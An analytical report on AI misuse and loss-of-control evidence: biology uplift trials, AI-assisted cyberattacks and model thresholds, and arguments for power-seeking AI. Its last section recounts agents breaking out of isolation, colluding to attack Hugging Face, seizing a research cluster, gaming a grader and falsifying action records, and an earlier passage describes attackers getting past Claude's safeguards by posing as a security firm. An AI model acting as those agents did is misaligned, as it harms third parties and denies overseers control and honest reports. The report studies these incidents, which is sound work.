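One exercise with Mythos 5.1, however, suggests that AI can stand in for scarce expertise, which is what CB-2 is about. Anthropic and an outside group gave five teams of biologists 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had only general microbiologists, and every team had help from people skilled at using AI. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of the generalists. The exercise involved only five teams and a defensive problem, so it does not establish that AI could replace a weapons specialist.

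Anthropic judged in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the upper threshold either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's results from two timed research exercises, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare earths. In both, more than 80% of participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model's errors of judgement were subtle and pervasive.

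Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but wants to know what result would have changed it, and doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. The complaint is fair, since the time saved nearly doubled within two months while feasibility stayed low, and Anthropic has not published a rule for weighing one against the other. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, also notes how much the CB-2 judgement depends on exercises run by people. These are closer to real work than automated tests, but they are slow, small and open to interpretation.

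### From test scores to the laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, 172 of which require interpreting an image. The average expert scores 22.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48% in February 2026 and Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in September, but Anthropic changed how it ran the test in between. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, says that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

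Anthropic ran a planning trial with Claude Opus 4 that was somewhat closer to the real task. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, either with the internet alone or with a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25% and the Claude group 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times, just under Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. Every participant still made critical errors. Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Opus 4.6 because it already applies the stronger safeguards to any model at least as capable as Opus 4.

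That trial required no laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people who do such work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the biological filters switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks in a laboratory, with no instruction except safety training. Together the tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was one that laboratories use as a tool. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

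The main outcome was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

Other results were more favourable to AI. Its users had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The clearest gain was in keeping cells alive, where 68.8% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. Even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and in 21 of those steps, more AI users than others succeeded. They then pooled the results across tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This pooled analysis deserves less weight than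 the main result because they chose it after seeing how few people had finished.

The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is good evidence against a dramatic benefit from these models, but not against a moderate one.

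Claude Opus 4 was among the models in the laboratory trial, so the results can be roughly compared with those of Anthropic's planning trial. In the planning trial, people with Opus 4 wrote plans that scored about two and a half times as high as plans written without it. In the laboratory trial, the estimated success rate on tasks was 1.4 times as high with AI as without it. Plan scores and success rates are different measures, but the gap suggests that much of the help AI gives with planning does not carry over to laboratory work.

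Participants' experience helps explain why. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any AI model, probably because a video shows what a procedure looks like. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners had no way to tell. Anthropic saw the same pattern when experts tested Mythos 5.1 more than a year later. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward.

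### Skill, materials and willing attackers

Sceptics often argue that the main obstacle to making a biological weapon is *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people pick up by working beside someone who already has it. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that safety assessments overrate this obstacle, creating a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemical work to build an explosive. His case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes do without a teacher. But we can't infer from one success how many others tried and failed, and someone who can make explosives can't necessarily grow a virus.

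The laboratory trial gives some support to both sides. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive, which specialists had expected to be hard without a mentor. Far fewer people completed the later tasks than the researchers had predicted. Tacit knowledge may therefore be a weaker barrier than sceptics think at some steps and a stronger one at others, and an attacker has to complete every step.

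Getting materials is a separate barrier, which the trial removed by providing the laboratory, equipment and supplies. Hong and colleagues also did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. A real attacker would have to get the facilities and materials and combine the steps without attracting attention. For example, suppliers of synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences. Anthropic has tested whether its models could help someone get past such checks, and Mythos 5.1 met all of the test's criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that a high score would mean the model's designs worked.

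An attacker must also get help from a model with safeguards, which participants in the trial did not have to do. Anthropic assumes that a beginner would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a trick that beats its filters only briefly would be of limited use. The company says it isn't confident about this, since someone might get a detailed plan in one session and then work from it alone. The filters also have gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that they did not run on conversations with the company's contractors for eleven months, until April 2026. No company's filters cover its rivals' models. In February Anthropic called its models' contribution to catastrophic risk in this category "very low but not negligible", and by September it described the risk as low.

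The hardest premise to test is that some people would use a biological weapon if they could. Past attacks are rare, either because hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic or because a fair number of people want to and can't. In the first case, better tools will change little. In the second, the record of attacks understates the danger, and AI could give those people the means to attack. We can't tell which is true from history alone, because either would leave the same short list of attacks.

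Anthropic's recent cases don't settle the question. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), the company withheld the names and countries of the scientists it blocked partly because it was unsure of their aims, even though the scientists had disguised the purpose of their research. None of the cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, so they also provide little evidence of what a malicious user could do with those models.

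Public alarm is not independent evidence either. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) observed that a burst of media coverage, often featuring the heads of AI companies and think tanks, shaped public debate and then government policy. Some of the organisations that now test for the danger began amid this alarm.

Defenders have two main replies to the sceptics. The first is that the laboratory trial is out of date. Its participants used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, because newer biology tools make fewer of the errors that held people back. This is a good reason to repeat the trial, but higher test scores since then do not show that a new trial would come out differently. Models were already beating experts on virology questions when the trial took place, and the beginners who used them still gained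 little.

The other reply is that averages matter less here than in most areas of crime, because one success could be enough. A government can tolerate slightly more burglary, but perhaps not one extra pandemic. How much AI helps the most able and persistent person who tries therefore matters most. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI helped some kinds of participant more than others, but only one task had enough successes for them to check. The reply is a sound reason to worry about even a small probability, but it doesn't help us estimate that probability.

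### What forecasters make of it

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths, and how various AI abilities would change that chance. Its full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), reports that the median expert's estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

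These are informed opinions about a hypothetical, and experts may overestimate AI's effect. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. Both predictions were too high, and the predicted benefit did not appear. The condition in the 2025 study is also partly a test score, and the trial gives good reason to doubt that such scores translate directly into practical help.

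*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which Anthropic cites in its Risk Report, reaches a similar figure by a different method. It models only lone attackers, using historical cases and expert estimates. If AI enabled an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The paper equates this increase to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year.

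Dividing the 12,000 deaths by the increase of 0.85 percentage points gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The expected harm is therefore large because of rare epidemics that kill many people, and in most years no such epidemic would occur. If the average epidemic killed a tenth as many people, the expected toll would fall to 1,200 a year, even if AI's capabilities stayed the same.

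The laboratory trial is a rough check on the assumption about graduates. Its best estimate was that AI slightly reduced the share of people who completed the central tasks, but at the upper end of the margin of error, AI could have raised that share from 6.6% to about 17%, an increase of just over 10 points. The trial therefore doesn't quite rule out the model's assumption, but making a dangerous virus without supplied materials would be considerably harder than what the participants did.

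### Why biology comes before chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Developers give biological weapons more attention than other CBRN weapons, mainly because living agents can multiply. A chemical attack harms only the people the substance reaches, so Anthropic expects that an attacker would need many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe, giving the authorities a chance to intervene after the first. An epidemic could grow from one release, perhaps before anyone realised there had been an attack.

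A radiological device, which scatters radioactive material, is limited in the same way as a chemical weapon, because the material does not reproduce. A nuclear explosion could kill on the scale of an epidemic, but AI cannot provide the fissile material. Knowledge and skill are a larger part of the obstacle to making a biological weapon, so AI could help more there.

Biology comes before chemistry because a single success could do much more damage, not because AI is necessarily more helpful in biology. When experts tested Mythos 5.1, two chemists compared its help to that of a knowledgeable specialist, a higher rating than the biologists' median, but a third chemist gave it zero. Three ratings that differ this much are weak evidence for ranking the fields by how useful AI is.

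## How is the case for cyber misuse made, and how strong is it?

Criminals and suspected state hackers already use AI to break into companies and public bodies, so the case for cyber misuse can draw on real attacks as well as forecasts. People still disagree about whether AI could turn frequent break-ins into a catastrophe, and whether it will help attackers more than defenders.

The argument uses terms from computer security. A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that an intruder could take advantage of. An *exploit* is a working method for doing so, and a *patch* repairs the flaw. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's makers don't yet know about, so they have had no chance to patch it.

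Those who worry about cyber misuse argue that AI makes attacks cheaper, lets one group run many at once, and opens hacking to people with less skill. They add that repair is slower than attack, because an intruder needs only one way in, while defenders have to confirm each flaw, write a patch, test it and get every user to install it. If AI speeds up attacks more than repairs, attackers could gain an advantage even when both sides have the same tools.

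AI could greatly increase the number of attempted cyberattacks and the chance that each one succeeds, but neither change makes a successful attack more destructive. The argument that successful attacks will become more destructive depends on a further claim, that AI will get attackers into well-defended systems that very few people can breach today.

### Attacks so far

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, a Chinese state-sponsored group got round Claude's safeguards by posing as a security company testing its clients' defences. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and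 The Hacker News (2025) reported that some attempts succeeded.

The 80 to 90% figure is Claude's share of the work, which is different from uplift. A state could presumably have hired more hackers to attack the same targets. The case is better evidence that AI saves attackers labour than that it gives them new abilities.

There is less evidence that AI helps people who couldn't otherwise mount a serious attack. *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) reports the company's boldest claim on this point. Anthropic's September 2026 report does include individual hacktivists alongside state-backed and criminal groups. But *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) notes that the company gives no overall figures for the misuse it detects, and Anthropic calls the cases notable rather than typical. As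 in the biological cases, none of these hackers used Anthropic's strongest models.

Reports from the autumn of 2026 give a better idea of the cost and speed of attacks. Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) describes attacks on more than 1,200 websites, with some of the successful intrusions costing about $50. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that Microsoft linked a tool called CyberStrikeAI to an intrusion at an internet provider. The attackers reached subscriber records and planted remote-control programs on three servers within 13 minutes. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that India's computer emergency team has warned of AI-assisted attacks that triggered unauthorised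 payments at financial and technology firms.

In late November, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents, four of which succeeded. Three targeted operators of critical infrastructure, which in Switzerland include electricity, water and telecommunications suppliers. Two of those three succeeded, but nobody reported major disruption. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) also reports that Italian officials had watched agents break into many systems within a few hours, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

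The British agency found that the attacks exploited old weaknesses, such as login details left in stored code and systems with default passwords or none, but it considers the attacks' speed, persistence and low cost new. These findings support the claims about cheap and numerous attacks much more than the claim about well-defended systems. Basic precautions would have removed many of the weaknesses. But many organisations had years to take them before AI agents existed and didn't, so the simplicity of the remedy is only partly reassuring.

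The best available count comes from the website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), which lists 289 published cases since 2023 in which attackers used AI or credible reports suggest that they did. The cases include frauds with cloned voices and faces as well as break-ins, and the compilers class 146 as confirmed. The list has 27 cases from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026 up to 17 November. The compilers warn that they can count only what somebody noticed and wrote up, so some of the increase may reflect greater interest in the subject.

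AI's role in these attacks has also changed. In every case from 2024, it only assisted a person. It did some or all of the attack work itself in 13 of the 80 cases from 2025 (16%) and 79 of the 177 from 2026 (45%). More reporting would not by itself raise that share, but security firms and journalists may now be more eager to publish cases in which AI acted alone.

### Thresholds for cyber offence

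OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework divides cyber capability into three tiers. In the lowest tier, a model gives about as much help as public sources, or some technical help with known methods. In the middle tier, it lets a small organisation work on a much larger scale by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. The middle tier is close to the High level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

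The top tier has the same definition as the Preparedness Framework's Critical level. A model meets it if, without human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them. A model also meets it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI released its first model with a High cyber rating in February 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned that the company could not rule out that another model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so.

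Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for known flaws in browser software. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in the same software that were made public more recently. On this test, Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

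These results fit the first definition of Critical fairly well, though it requires "many" critical systems and OpenAI's published examples come from browsers and an operating system, where flaws matter a great deal because the software is so widely used. An attack on a whole organisation whose staff were watching for intruders would be better evidence for the second definition, but OpenAI gave no such example.

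A model can be rated Critical without every customer getting these abilities. OpenAI first limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. When the company tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters back up these refusals, and they are needed because a hacker can easily rephrase a refused request and try again.

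Such controls work only while the developer runs the model. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, run it on their own computers and modify it. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network. The best American models averaged 28.5. According to NIST, the American standards agency, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks.

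Moonshot tried a different safeguard for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and training exercises, but kept general coding skills. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports that the company did not want to release open weights that pushed the limits of cyber capability. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%.

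The cuts had a modest effect. Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3% of the tasks, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Without the cuts, the new model would have gained about 57 points over Kimi K3, and the cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The effect was probably small because much of the skill needed to exploit software is ordinary skill at understanding and writing code, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Someone with the weights could also try to train the missing knowledge back in.

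Moonshot arguably met its own aim, since by its count a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%. But that score limits what the cuts achieved, because a hacker who found K3.1 Pro too weak could switch to DeepSeek's model.

### The dispute over Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking skills. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several tests, and its release had not led to a disaster.

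Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. To measure exploitation, the research group combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI found that some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Several of the tests were also too easy to separate the two models.

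In CyScenarioBench, one of the harder tests, models must complete simulated attacks from start to finish. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on it at the end of 2025. Epoch AI lists scores of 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for its successor, Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after some of the organisations got access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations may have found more flaws just because they searched more. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

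Results from curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, support that suspicion. After its maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found only one more vulnerability, of low severity. The security firm AISLE also reported that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large body of code. The security expert Schneier goes further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI concludes more cautiously that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious, both of which save defenders time.

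If older models could already find many flaws, keeping Mythos from the public did little to stop attackers from finding them. It did more to keep attackers from getting working exploits, the area where Epoch AI found a clear jump in capability. Defenders can also use an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, but they still have to fix the flaw.

Neither kind of test shows whether the model could defeat an alert organisation. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. But the institute could not determine whether Mythos Preview could meaningfully attack well-defended systems, as Quinn reported for the technology site Digit.

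### Project Glasswing and the pace of repair

The main reply to the case for cyber misuse is that defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws before attackers reach them. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, is a practical test of this. Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, and also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

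According to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (May 2026), the partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their own software within a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Defenders who own their code and have staff to repair it can clearly benefit.

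Open-source software is harder to repair because volunteers maintain much of it. Mythos Preview flagged an estimated 6,202 serious vulnerabilities in the projects Anthropic scanned. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were serious. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious vulnerabilities to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

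Anthropic expected many more patches, since software makers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public. Nearly five months after the launch, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the company's public ledger. By then Anthropic had reported 26,153 findings of all severities, but the ledger listed only 202 (0.8%) as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, and Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability data, could not reconcile the two numbers.

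The fraction is tiny on either count, but it makes the danger look greater than it is. Most of the 26,153 findings had not yet reached a maintainer, and some will turn out to be minor or mistaken. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%. An unrepaired flaw is also less dangerous while only Anthropic knows about it.

That secrecy may not last. Garrity found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them, which suggests other people are finding the same ones. Attackers with similar tools could find them too. Anthropic has since said it will gradually shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to reporting them, fixing them and getting patches installed.

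AI can also speed up repairs. Businesses used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They were this fast mostly because they were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers, which suggests the delay comes as much from how people organise the work as from what AI can do. A patch protects only those who install it, and the Swiss authorities say attackers' agents often look for known, unpatched flaws.

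Anthropic expects AI to make important software much safer in the long run, but only after a dangerous period in which people find flaws quickly and repair them slowly. This forecast is plausible for browsers and cloud services, whose makers can send out updates within days, but less convincing for old equipment that nobody maintains. Moonshot argues that open-weight models could help owners inspect such equipment, but somebody would still have to pay for the repairs.

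### Cyber and biological misuse compared

Cyber misuse is much more frequent than biological misuse. Companies and governments have documented AI-assisted break-ins, thefts and fraudulent payments, whereas the biological cases that Anthropic disclosed in September were research projects, most of them apparently civilian. Hackers can also make money from an attack, and if it fails they can try again the next day, while someone trying to make a biological weapon needs materials and weeks of laboratory work for each attempt.

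The data on cyber capability are better too. Testers can run a model against real software and see within hours whether the exploit works. The closest equivalent in biology, the laboratory trial with beginners, took eight weeks. Data on actual harm are weaker in both fields. Nobody knows how many of the 177 attacks recorded in 2026 would have happened without AI, or how much less damage those attacks would have done.

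AI's hacking skills are also unusually useful to defenders, who have to find a flaw before they can repair it. A filter that blocked every request for help with vulnerabilities would also block much of this repair work, so OpenAI and Anthropic offer their strongest cyber tools to selected defenders. Biological research can lead to vaccines and treatments, but developing a vaccine and giving it to millions of people takes far longer than sending out a software update.

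People can usually reverse more of the damage from a cyberattack than from an epidemic. They can disconnect machines, restore backups and change passwords, though they can't take back stolen secrets or revive a patient who died because a hospital's systems failed. An epidemic is much harder to stop once it is spreading, and the deaths it causes can't be reversed.

People disagree most about how bad the worst case could be. Malicious software can copy itself from machine to machine, somewhat as a virus spreads between people. NotPetya spread this way without AI, but it did far less damage than Covid-19. Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos* covers opinions ranging from a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars to the view that small open models can do similar things to Mythos. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, urges governments to treat these capabilities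 as an urgent national security risk.

To kill as many people as a pandemic, a cyberattack would probably have to shut down services such as power, water and hospitals across a large area, and keep them down despite engineers' efforts to restore them. The intruders who got into two Swiss infrastructure operators in November caused no major disruption. They may have been unable to do more, or may not have tried. The Swiss authorities don't know who they were.

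## How is the case for loss of control made, and how strong is it?

Until 2026 the case for loss of control rested mainly on reasoning about AI systems that nobody had built yet. Between July and October of that year, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government reported that models under test had attacked real organisations without being instructed to. These incidents make several steps of the argument more believable, but they are weaker evidence that people could lose control permanently, because every attack ended within weeks.

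### What counts as losing control

The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. The EU's code of practice defines it more broadly, covering any risk from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals among the possible sources.

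OpenAI uses the main sentence of the EU's definition of loss of control in its Frontier Governance Framework but lists fewer sources: misalignment, deception and self-improvement. OpenAI also counts it as loss of control when a model evades the controls of its developer or user.

Whether loss of control has already happened depends on the definition. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 had escaped the isolation OpenAI put them in, so the incident fits OpenAI's definition. It doesn't fit the International AI Safety Report's definition, because OpenAI found the agents and began stopping the runs the same month.

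The phrase "loss of control" also covers both AI systems taking control and people handing it over, which the UK government distinguished in 2023. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report called these active and passive loss of control. In the active form, a system resists correction by hiding what it does, getting around restrictions or preventing people from switching it off. In the passive form, people can still switch the system off, but doing so would cause too much harm.

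Many writers now treat the passive form of loss of control as a kind of disempowerment. The most detailed argument from philosophers and AI researchers is about systems that resist human control.

### From capable agents to a permanent loss

The best-known version of the argument is in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which Hadshar's shorter threat model draws on. Carlsmith starts with systems that can make and carry out plans, understand their own situation, and outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as research, business and hacking. He argues that companies and governments will have strong reasons to build these systems, and that some of the systems will have aims nobody intended. Some of those will seek power, because power helps with most aims. The argument concludes that people will fail to correct them in time and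 that the result will be permanent.

According to the step about power, a system could seek power because it helps with a task, without wanting to dominate anyone. The system can't finish its task if someone switches it off, and money, computing power and access to other computers make most tasks easier. Even a system whose only aim is to pass a test could therefore try to stay on and gain these resources. But most tasks are small, and a system that works for an hour and then stops has little use for lasting power. The step is more convincing for agents that pursue an open-ended goal for weeks.

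Hadshar points out a tension in the step about unintended aims. To cause a catastrophe, a faulty aim must look good enough that people deploy the system where the stakes are high, but then depart enormously from what they wanted. The boat that went round in circles failed too visibly for people to deploy it in such a setting. Hadshar also cites an experiment in which more capable agents strayed further from the intended goal than less capable ones, sometimes abruptly. If that holds more generally, a fault could become visible only in stronger systems.

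Engineers normally find faults and fix them, so defenders of the loss-of-control argument must explain why engineers would fail to do so here. They suggest that a capable system might behave well only while testers are watching, or act faster than its supervisors can follow. Companies might also keep using a system they know is flawed because their rivals are using theirs.

### Multiplying the steps

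Carlsmith gave each step a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones had come true, and then multiplied them.

| Step, by 2070 | Chance if the earlier steps hold | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a realistic cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
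| Some flawed systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5% |

The total was about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. Part of such a rise can come from time passing. Anyone who now regards the first two rows as settled, because companies are already racing to build such agents, gets almost 10% by multiplying the other four numbers, unchanged.

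Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of successive steps understates the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI takeover, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Almost anything looks unlikely if you split it into enough steps, because people tend to give each step a middling probability. Six steps at 50% give less than 2%, while six at 90% give 53%. People also forget that each step's probability should assume the earlier steps have happened. If the first four have happened, things have already gone badly wrong, and the fifth ought to look likelier than it does today. The steps also describe only one route to disaster, so the probability of any other route would have to be added.

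The method can also overstate the danger. Few people like to assign 1% to a step that serious researchers believe in, but a single step that unlikely would make the total very small. If both of Carlsmith's 40% figures were 5%, the product would fall below 0.1%. Other researchers who reviewed the argument and put in their own numbers got totals from less than 0.001% to more than 75%.

With a range that wide, a government can't use the multiplication to work out how big the risk is. It is more useful for finding out where two people disagree and which new facts should change their minds. The evidence from 2026 is mainly about whether models acquire unintended aims and whether those aims lead them to seek power.

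### Learning to please the grader

Developers train their strongest models partly by reinforcement learning. A grader, often another program, scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers hope the model will learn to do the task well, but it might instead learn to pursue whatever the grader rewards, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. The two are hard to tell apart because good work usually scores well.

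In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose wishes it followed. The later versions followed the grader's wishes more often.

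This directly supports the step about unintended aims, because the preference grew during ordinary training. But the evidence comes from one run of one model, and safety training might have weakened or removed the preference. A preference for good scores is also different from a preference for power, though the two are connected because a model can raise its score by tampering with the grader, which may require access that nobody has given it.

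### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents looked for that kind of access in July 2026, while the company was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data. Of these tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some are impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents involved in the incident discussed with one another.

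OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and offline, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, did the study with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

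The agents were trying to cheat, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. Most of them already had the right answers by illegitimate means, but they believed the grader would check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, and the operation did not improve their scores.

The agents knew they were exceeding their limits. In their written reasoning, which developers can read, they described Hugging Face as an outside party and the attack as probably unauthorised. Some agents refused on ethical grounds and left. But of the 533 that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it. METR attributes this to the agents' belief that the group's research into cheating would be useful and to their general inclination to help other agents. One agent stopped because it thought the next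 step would do unauthorised harm, but continued after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission.

OpenAI also found that some agents abandoned their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group later. In 2023 Hadshar knew of no public example of a misaligned system seeking power. This incident comes close, though the agents sought power for a very small purpose. In the week after the attack on Hugging Face, they also gained full administrative control of a computing cluster that OpenAI used for research. OpenAI's security alarms caught the activity on 19 July. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages, but the people who handled the first security problem in early July did not recognise the significance of this.

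It is less clear whether the agents meant to deceive people. They worked hard at falsifying the records of their own actions, and METR found false entries in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 records, all of them small and obvious tests. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation and summarised it under the same title, says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Their target was the automatic grader. This is somewhat reassuring about their intent, but a false record would also mislead a human investigator.

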